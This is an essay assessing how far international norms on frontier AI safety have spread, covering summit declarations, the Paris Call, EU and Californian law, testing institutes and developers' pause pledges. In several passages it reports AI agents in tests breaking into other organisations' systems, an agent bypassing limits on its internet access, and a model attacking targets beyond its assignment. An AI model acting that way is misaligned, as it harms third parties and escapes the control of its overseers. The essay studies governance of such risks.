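The summit declarations of 2023, 2025 and 2026 attracted 28, 58 and 86 states, but this growth does not show a norm cascade, because their subject changed from the dangers of frontier models to access and inclusion. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* reports that the 2026 New Delhi declaration recommends "industry-led voluntary measures" on security, so a company that tests nothing does not violate it. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) notes that the United States and Britain did not sign the 2025 statement. Britain complained that the statement did not deal adequately with national security, so a government that wants stronger rules can also refuse to sign.

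In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel. Governments that voted in favor agreed that somebody should study the dangers, but not that developers must do anything about them.

Although 79 states voted for Russia's resolution, it is even less relevant, because a government could follow it fully and still let its companies release untested models. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, the resolution warns against a few companies and states monopolizing AI and excludes military uses. The vote mainly shows how many governments will support a text about access, even when most Western countries oppose it.

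The clearest statement of the safeguards norm by a group of governments is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Norway and Finland launched. It asks for mandatory testing before release, enough access for evaluators to judge the risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could convene states when models cross "capability thresholds". This comes close to the pacing norm, but the states would only meet, without anyone having to stop. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

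Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, thinks the call could even cause delay. He says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years, while the companies carried on. He says governments should enforce the laws they already have, including those against computer attacks.

The Bridgetown summit in Barbados did not try to produce an agreement. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres asked for an international framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. His envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said beforehand that the framework was a structure for countries building their own safety systems, not a treaty or regulation. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organizers expected Chinese experts. The meeting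 also covered other subjects. WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the Emirati minister spoke at one roundtable about AI that reflects local languages and heritage.

### How many states signed the Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting where participants, most of them joining by video, agreed on the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit, Gill put the total at 17 states, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.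 Macron later claimed a total of 18 leaders.

The text stayed open for endorsement, and Canada wrote on its page that the list was "being updated", which explains most of the growth. The gap between 17 and 18 could come from one late signature, or from counting a leader who does not represent a state, such as the president of the European Commission.

The figure of nine signatories is more doubtful. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, summarizes a communiqué from the French presidency that names the participating governments, which together with France are the same nine. So three governments may have signed overnight, or Dutch officials may have copied the list of participants. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Finland's president confirmed his support for the declaration. It also reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of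 his country's AI Security Institute, and that Japan's, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, but neither remark shows that the leader's country signed.

The wording was not quite settled either. The Élysée's copy of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the results the signatories urgently want, but the Canadian copy leaves it out.

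The Paris Call commits developers to more than the earlier summit texts did. They promise to disclose known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to be able to shut down or pause their models even during training and internal use. The July attack on Hugging Face came from agents in a test, so a rule that covered only products on sale would not have applied. But the text does not specify how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to pause it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories set no shared limits on risk and that the French Center for AI Safety, one of the groups behind the call for red lines, thinks the declaration is too weak. The US Treasury secretary took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

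On December 2, Macron was back at the Élysée with eight European companies, including the AI developer Mistral, to launch projects that would speed up AI development in Europe. "Europeans have no other option but to accelerate," he said, in a translation of his words in HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii*. He added that Europe could win the race and wanted to. The leaders of Finland and the Netherlands, which had both signed the Paris Call, also took part. The call does not ask anyone to slow down, so they were not breaking a promise, and European developers are behind the American ones. But the pacing norm is meant to restrain the reasoning that "we must win the race."

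### Laws and the White House Accord

The safeguards norm is already law in some places. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine violators up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. In July 2026 the EU postponed the act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), but kept its duties on the most powerful models. South Korea has also set safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

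The act comes closest to the pacing norm by letting the Commission order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, though the Commission cannot stop the developer from training the same model in California.

A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Neither law raises the number of countries that have adopted the norm, but several of the world's leading developers have their headquarters in California. The laws may not last, however, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

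Trump nevertheless supports some of the same duties if companies accept them voluntarily. On September 29, 2026, he signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. At the Security Council, the United States also favored working with companies over international controls.

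### Institutes and professional staff

Government institutes that test frontier models are the most likely to sustain the safeguards norm if campaigners and ministers lose interest. Britain set one up in 2023, and the United States, Japan and others followed. The Paris Call gives their international network a role in making test results comparable between countries.

Their staff can measure a danger that ministers otherwise know only from speeches. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the British institute tested a version of OpenAI's leading model before its release, with the safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. The model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model. But the institute has no power to block a release.

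It is also unclear which norm these institutes would spread. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025, and the American one dropped "safety" from its name. Their network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Officials could become very good at measuring what models can do without believing that a developer ought to act on a bad result.

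Most countries also have few people who could do this work. Gill cited World Bank figures of 500 computer incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. Some governments are trying to build the expertise. The UN supports a network of 27 centers for AI training and research. Norway will make the safety of frontier AI its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

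The developers' engineers see problems first, and more than a thousand of them signed the July letter asking for the means to slow down. The Paris Call promises secure channels for whistleblowers. But AI engineers are not licensed, so they cannot lose a license for endangering people, as a doctor can. A junior engineer who objects to a training run has no professional rule to cite against her manager.

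### What the developers promised and did

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This was already a version of the pacing norm, although each company chose its own thresholds.

Later promises were weaker. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on.

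Some critics argued in 2026 that laboratories' standards erode gradually in this way. A company compares each revision with its previous policy or its rivals' policies, so the change looks small and nobody has to justify the total change from the original promise. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found something similar at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the booster rockets' seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable.

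Anthropic disputed whether one company should pause alone when its safeguards are inadequate, but it did not deny that developers should pause in that situation. The dispute is therefore over application, in Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's sense. However, the leading laboratories are usually close together, so an exception for companies without a significant lead could cover nearly every case.

But the companies' conduct later that year does not fit a steady decline. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 20, an agent in another training run bypassed limits on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, as Press Trust of India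 reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

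Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI said in September that it paused because its safeguards had to catch up with its models, which is the reason the pacing norm requires. Shelving a major release also meant giving up revenue. But a company whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits and prosecution, so it has good reason to stop whether or not it accepts the norm. Both companies also decided for themselves what to pause and for how long. On September 1, between its two pauses, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk. Two days later, it began releasing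 the model to selected customers, with the most powerful cyber functions restricted. OpenAI itself judged these safeguards sufficient and didn't need the agreement of any outside body.

A company can delay its own product without accepting that others ought to do the same. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that it had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

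### The scores

A generous count of the states that have adopted the safeguards norm is 43, or 22 percent of UN members. It includes the 27 EU members and South Korea, which have binding laws; the 12 other states among the first signatories of the Norwegian-Finnish call; and the three that appear only on the Dutch list for the Paris Call. The two calls have since gained up to 21 more signatories between them. If these were all different states not already counted, the total would be 64, just under a third of UN members. The true figure is probably lower, because some are likely to be EU members or to have signed both calls.

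| Indicator | Safeguards norm | Pacing norm | Prohibition norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of adopters | Emergence: 43 to 64 states, most of them by declaration only | Emergence: no state has made it law, and France has come close to stating it | Emergence: none of the intergovernmental texts asks for it |
| Critical states | Emergence: the United States accepts voluntary duties, and neither it nor China signed the Paris Call | Emergence: the United States rejects it | Emergence: none |
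| Precision of the text | Between emergence and cascade: detailed law in the EU, competing texts elsewhere | Emergence: no agreed test of when safeguards lag | Emergence: no agreed definition of superintelligence |
| Binding force | Between emergence and cascade: law in 28 countries and some US states | Emergence: company policies and proposed laws | Emergence: public letters |
| Institutions | Between emergence and cascade: testing institutes and a UN panel, mostly without powers over developers | Emergence: no body that can order a pause in training | Emergence: campaign groups |
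| Violators' justifications | Cascade: companies report failures and promise to improve | Cascade: companies claim an exception when rivals carry on | Emergence: developers openly defend building more capable AI |
| Others' reactions | Emergence: governments mention incidents but seldom censure a company | Emergence: mainly campaigners, employees and a few legislators object | Emergence: campaigners object |
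| Conduct when compliance is costly | Emergence: some testing and disclosure, which outsiders cannot fully check | Emergence: short pauses that the companies control | Emergence: no leading developer has given up the goal |
| Overall | Late emergence | Early emergence | Very early emergence |

The strongest evidence for the pacing norm is how developers justify departing from it. When Anthropic weakened its pledge, it claimed an exception, as the United States did for its mines in Korea. But this evidence comes from a few developers that talk about safety more than most, and they may have been addressing their own staff, so it reveals little about what governments expect.

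The safeguards norm is still in the emergence stage, mainly because of how governments have reacted. The Norwegian-Finnish call complains that AI systems recently gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems", but it does not name the companies that built them. Governments did not treat the July attack as they would treat a breach of the ban on chemical weapons. Their response could change, since the US Federal Trade Commission is investigating several laboratories, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

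### The case for a higher score and for a lower one

Someone who thinks the safeguards norm is already in a cascade could object to counting all 193 UN members, because most have no frontier developer to regulate. The norm looks much stronger among the few that do. France must apply the EU's law, Britain tests models before their release, and American developers face a Californian law as well as the White House Accord. Support is also growing quickly. The Norwegian-Finnish call went from 20 states to 32 in about two months, and Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. A norm can also cascade without a treaty, as women's suffrage did.

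The suffrage comparison is the weakest part of this case, because a country that let women vote had done what the norm required, while a leader who signs the Norwegian-Finnish call has only asked companies and other governments to act. The argument about which countries should count is better, but it gives more weight to the United States and China, and neither has a national law that clearly enforces the norm against catastrophic risks.

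The best argument for a lower score starts with how the safeguards worked in July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI didn't find out until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. A developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed, so a promise to report incidents may mean little in practice. The promises were also easy to make because they came just after an attack that had alarmed people. If the next year passes quietly, governments that signed in the autumn of 2026 may lose interest, as they did after Bletchley. On this view, the safeguards norm is still in early emergence, and the EU's law is a regional exception.

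That seems too pessimistic, because the EU's duties remain binding even if interest fades, and officials could still fine a company for hiding an incident. A first large fine, and whether the US government defended the company against it, would be better evidence of the norm's strength than another declaration.

The pacing norm may deserve a slightly higher score, since the heads of several leading companies endorsed slowing down in September and OpenAI gave up a release. It may also deserve a lower one, if companies paused because they feared legal liability and if Macron's call to accelerate is typical of governments whose companies are behind. Public support is the only serious argument for scoring the prohibition norm higher, and no government has yet turned that support into a proposal that other states could sign.

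## What a cascade on frontier AI would require

Norms have tended to tip once one-third of states adopt them, which is 65 of the UN's 193 members. Between 43 and 64 states already support the safeguards norm, so it may be anywhere from one to 22 states short. The pacing and prohibition norms have no clear adopters and would need all 65. A few more summits could probably produce the missing signatures for the safeguards norm, but those signatures would change little unless they came from the right states.

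### The states that 65 others cannot replace

The United States has roughly 75 percent of the performance of tracked AI supercomputers, and Europe has just under 5 percent, according to Townhall's *An Anduril Co-Founder Just Gave Emmanuel Macron a Brutal Reality Check* (2026). Townhall, a conservative opinion site, names no source for these figures, which exclude untracked machines. If the figures are roughly right, about three-quarters of this computing power would remain outside the norm even if the other 192 UN members all adopted and obeyed it.

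The critical states for frontier AI are those that host the leading developers or control the production of chips.

| Place | Why it is critical | Position on the safeguards norm |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the chip designer Nvidia | Accepts voluntary duties, rejects international control |
| China | The main rivals of the American developers | Wants stronger regulation, but did not sign the Paris Call |
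| Taiwan | TSMC, which makes almost all the most advanced AI chips | Outside the UN |
| Netherlands | ASML, the only maker of the machines TSMC needs | Signed the Paris Call and must apply EU law |

The United States and China matter most, because their companies could break the norm. Taiwan and the Netherlands have no leading developer, but they could withhold chips or chipmaking machines from a company that broke it. They would be very unlikely to do this to an American company, since both rely on the United States for their defense.

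If 65 states that are home to no leading AI developer adopted the norm, they would be in much the same position as the members of the nuclear ban treaty, who renounced weapons they did not have. The main difference is that these states are customers of the AI companies, which gives them some leverage.

### Recognizing and verifying a breach

In 1986, Swedish instruments detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government admitted the accident. AI agents that break out of a test leave no such trace, and it may be unclear whose they are. Even OpenAI needed several days to link the July attack to its own agents.

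A reporting deadline would help other states tell when a developer had violated the norm. Developers might, for example, have to report a break-in by their models within three days of discovering it. The Paris Call is a modest step toward openness. Libnanews reports that evaluations are to cover malicious use and loss of control, and that non-sensitive results are to go into a public directory. Anyone could then see which models have no entry, but this would reveal little if companies called most of their results sensitive.

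Guterres asked the Bridgetown summit for comparable assessments and common terminology, according to WAM (2026). Without them, two companies can both say they tested for loss of control even if one ran a thorough test and the other a trivial one.

The pacing and prohibition norms are harder to verify because a breach may be a training run inside a data center. Miotti writes in Persuasion that the Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of a large AI data center in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025. But the images do not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

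Satellite images also do not show who is using the chips. On November 16, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in data centers abroad, where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Inspectors would therefore probably need the operators' records as well as satellite images, but neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have offered such records.

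### Market access as leverage

So far a government or company loses little by refusing the safeguards norm. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the Paris Call's principles, according to the news agency dpa-AFX. Kommersant reports that he later proposed an international system of requirements for developers and independent tests before release, and that he wants to discuss common standards with the United States and China.

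A country without a leading AI developer can still refuse to buy from one. France could do so even if Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the American weapons maker Anduril, were right that nothing relevant to technology happens there. Stephens gave that as his reason for calling Macron's views on AI companies' liability "genuinely hilarious".

With this kind of leverage, the size of the adopters' markets matters more than the number of adopters. Suppose complying would do a government 12 units of harm, disapproval from every other state 10, and losing every foreign market 15. If a third of states adopt the norm and make up 60 percent of the market, staying out does 3.3 + 9 = 12.3 units of harm, so the government joins. If that third makes up only 20 percent, staying out does 3.3 + 3 = 6.3 units, so the government stays out.

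Macron's threat is not very credible yet. In June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company took them offline to comply. Macron then forcefully urged the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). After that plea, he will struggle to convince anyone in November that he would refuse American models.

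Europe also needs American chips. Macron calls its dependence on Nvidia "very, very high" in Hindustan Times' *Emmanuel Macron says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang poses no security threat*. If Europe closed its market, the United States could respond by restricting chip sales. But American companies would then lose customers, and Macron warned in June that their value could fall if Washington cut off foreign access.

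The condition would also need more exact rules than the Paris Call contains. According to Libnanews, the French communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions. A regulator would find it hard to reject a product on the grounds that its maker had failed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The EU's power to order a dangerous model off its market is a better starting point, because the AI Act sets specific duties. But neither that power nor a strict condition would cover models that a developer trains and uses only internally.

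### Support at home and access abroad

Pressure from abroad is unlikely to persuade the United States to adopt the norm unless Americans want it too, and some of their politicians do. In a November post, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She was responding to Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who had written that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. But one representative is far from a majority, and Trump, who opposes "any form of globalist regulation", could veto a bill. Miotti counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who want binding limits on superintelligence, but they have no power to make laws in California.

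In China, support would have to come mainly from officials, because few groups can campaign in public. Simmons's explanation of how treaties work, in which citizens hold their government to its promises, therefore does not apply well there.

Developing countries could supply most of the additional adopters, but the American decision in June gave them a new reason to suspect that rich countries will use safety as a reason to deny them technology. If the United States cuts off even its allies on security grounds, Ghana cannot expect better treatment. Developing countries would therefore find it easier to accept a text that imposes duties if it also promised them access to the technology, for example by allowing buyers in every participating country to purchase any model that passes the agreed tests. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which states that renounce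 nuclear weapons may share in peaceful nuclear technology.

Some companies might support such a bargain. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in Bridgetown that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread faster in the global South, where Microsoft would like to sell it. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was less interested in access than in the concentration of power, which she said only governments willing to regulate could rein in. Leaders who share her view may see common rules as a way to gain some influence over companies richer than their countries.

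### What the Hugging Face attack changed

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that wars and depressions open the way to new norms partly by discrediting old ideas. The July attack was much smaller, but it discredited the idea that a developer can safely test dangerous capabilities with nobody outside watching. OpenAI paused part of its training, Amodei cited the attack as a reason to slow down, and in November the Paris Call covered models still in training or internal use.

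Some of this might have happened without the attack. At the G7 summit in June, a month before it, Altman had already asked for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing". Some democracies also planned to start building a platform for common standards within months, according to AWP's *G7-Gipfel*. The Élysée text of the Paris Call lists the G7 meeting among the efforts it builds on. There would therefore probably have been a call even without the attack, but its content and urgency would have been different.

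It did not change the American position on binding rules. Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi agreed in September to alert each other to AI incidents, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Governments also did not treat the attack as an offense that OpenAI had to explain to other countries.

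After Chernobyl, by contrast, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months. The accident was far worse, and radiation had crossed many borders, but negotiators could also start from guidelines that experts had published in 1985. This fits Legro's point that even a catastrophe may not displace an old practice if no alternative is ready. No comparable draft had wide support when the AI agents attacked in July. One of the most useful things campaigners can do now may be to write a short text on reporting AI incidents and get governments to comment on it before the next attack.

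A second shock could also hurt the norm. If Chinese agents shut down an American hospital, many in Washington would conclude that the United States needed more powerful AI soon.

### Four routes

| Route | What would show by December 2027 that it is working |
|---|---|
| A small club that expands | Members set a deadline for reporting incidents, apply it to one of their own companies, and gain the United States or China as a member |
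| A treaty outside consensus forums | A government names a date for negotiating a binding text, and at least one critical state takes part |
| A US-China understanding that others follow | Both governments publish the same testing rule, and one reports a civilian incident to the other |
| Companies before states | Outside evaluators publish a bad result, and the company delays its model because of it |

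The Norwegian-Finnish call and the Paris Call have created the beginnings of a club whose members could tighten its text. The risk is that the club grows by weakening its demands. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* reports that a Finnish minister, Lulu Ranne, thought the Bridgetown summit had heeded the Norwegian-Finnish call. But her ministry summarized the summit's main message as human-centric development and a fairer sharing of benefits, which is much vaguer than mandatory testing.

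Britain wants to take the matter to the G20, the group of major economies it will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes that leaders will ratify a global agreement on AI in Manchester that November, according to AP's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. The G20 includes the United States and China, both of which the club needs. But it works by consensus, so any member could weaken the text, as the military powers have done in the talks on autonomous weapons.

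A treaty that states could adopt by majority vote would avoid this problem and could reach 65 members fastest. Nobody has yet taken the lead on one, as Canada did for land mines. According to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, Guterres wants states to draw up within a year the framework he proposed in Bridgetown, but that framework would not be a treaty. He leaves office at the end of December and can only recommend the subject to his successor. A treaty without the United States and China would probably stall, as the nuclear ban treaty has.

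A US-China understanding would start with the states that matter most. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is a precedent. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it, and about a hundred other states signed within months, though France and China refused. Tests in the atmosphere were easy to detect from abroad, and the three powers gave up relatively little because they could still test underground.

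The current talks are less advanced. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed when they met in Shenzhen on November 19 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control, without mentioning military decisions in particular. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A published text would be a good sign, because other states cannot follow an unwritten understanding.

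**Frontier AI companies** are few, and they can change their conduct without waiting for a parliament to act. By Macron's count, 11 AI leaders have signed the Paris Call. On December 4, representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the London launch of the Ditchley Foundation's ten principles, which include keeping humans in control at all times. King Charles III was also there. But attending the launch did not commit the companies to anything, and companies have already weakened their own promises when rivals got close. Mediafax also lists the heads of Nvidia and Meta among those who want development to continue quickly.

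The small club and the companies look like the most promising routes for the safeguards norm, because the EU can already enforce some of its duties against companies that sell there. The pacing norm seems to require an agreement between the United States and China.

### Rivalry, speed and cover for racing

The strongest reason to doubt a cascade is that, among rivals, each new adopter could make staying out more attractive, as with weapons. A developer that carried on while the others slowed down could gain a very profitable lead, and perhaps military superiority for its country. Bessent reasons this way when he says that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

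This objection is weaker against the safeguards norm. A company that reports a break-in by its agents loses some reputation but little of its lead, and its rivals learn how to avoid the same accident. Bessent said that competition had no bearing on the agreement about military decisions, so rivals can evidently agree when neither has to give up much. The objection is much stronger against the pacing norm. The usual reply is that an AI nobody can control would also endanger the country that built it. That gives both governments a reason to slow down together, but only if each believes in the danger and can check what the other is doing.

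Other critics think norms come too late for AI. The norm of women's suffrage took generations to emerge, while developers replace their leading models within months. In Bridgetown, Mottley said that "the horse has already bolted from the stables". Miotti's doubts about how long monitoring will remain possible also support this concern.

But suffragists had to win over dozens of governments one at a time, while a handful of companies in two countries train most of the leading AI models. California's law shows that a rule can restrain those companies long before 65 states adopt it. States also moved quickly on land mines and after Chernobyl. The critics are probably right about internalization, though. Teaching engineers to treat a failed safety test as a reason to stop, whatever their manager says, could take many years, and companies may build the most dangerous models before then.

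A third objection is that a weak norm may help companies and governments to keep racing, much as Hathaway feared that countries could ratify a treaty instead of reforming. Macron called for acceleration only weeks after the Paris Call, and one of the eight firms that joined him was ASML, whose machines give the Netherlands its leverage. The United States restricted China's access to chips three days before the American and Chinese presidents discussed controlling AI together.

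Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's research suggests that activists can use even an empty promise to hold a government to account. To do so, they need a promise precise enough to break. A developer that promised to be able to shut down its models has clearly broken its promise if it can't, but it could defend almost anything if it had only promised "responsible" development. Campaigners therefore have good reason to insist on dates and specific duties in the next agreement, even if fewer governments sign it.
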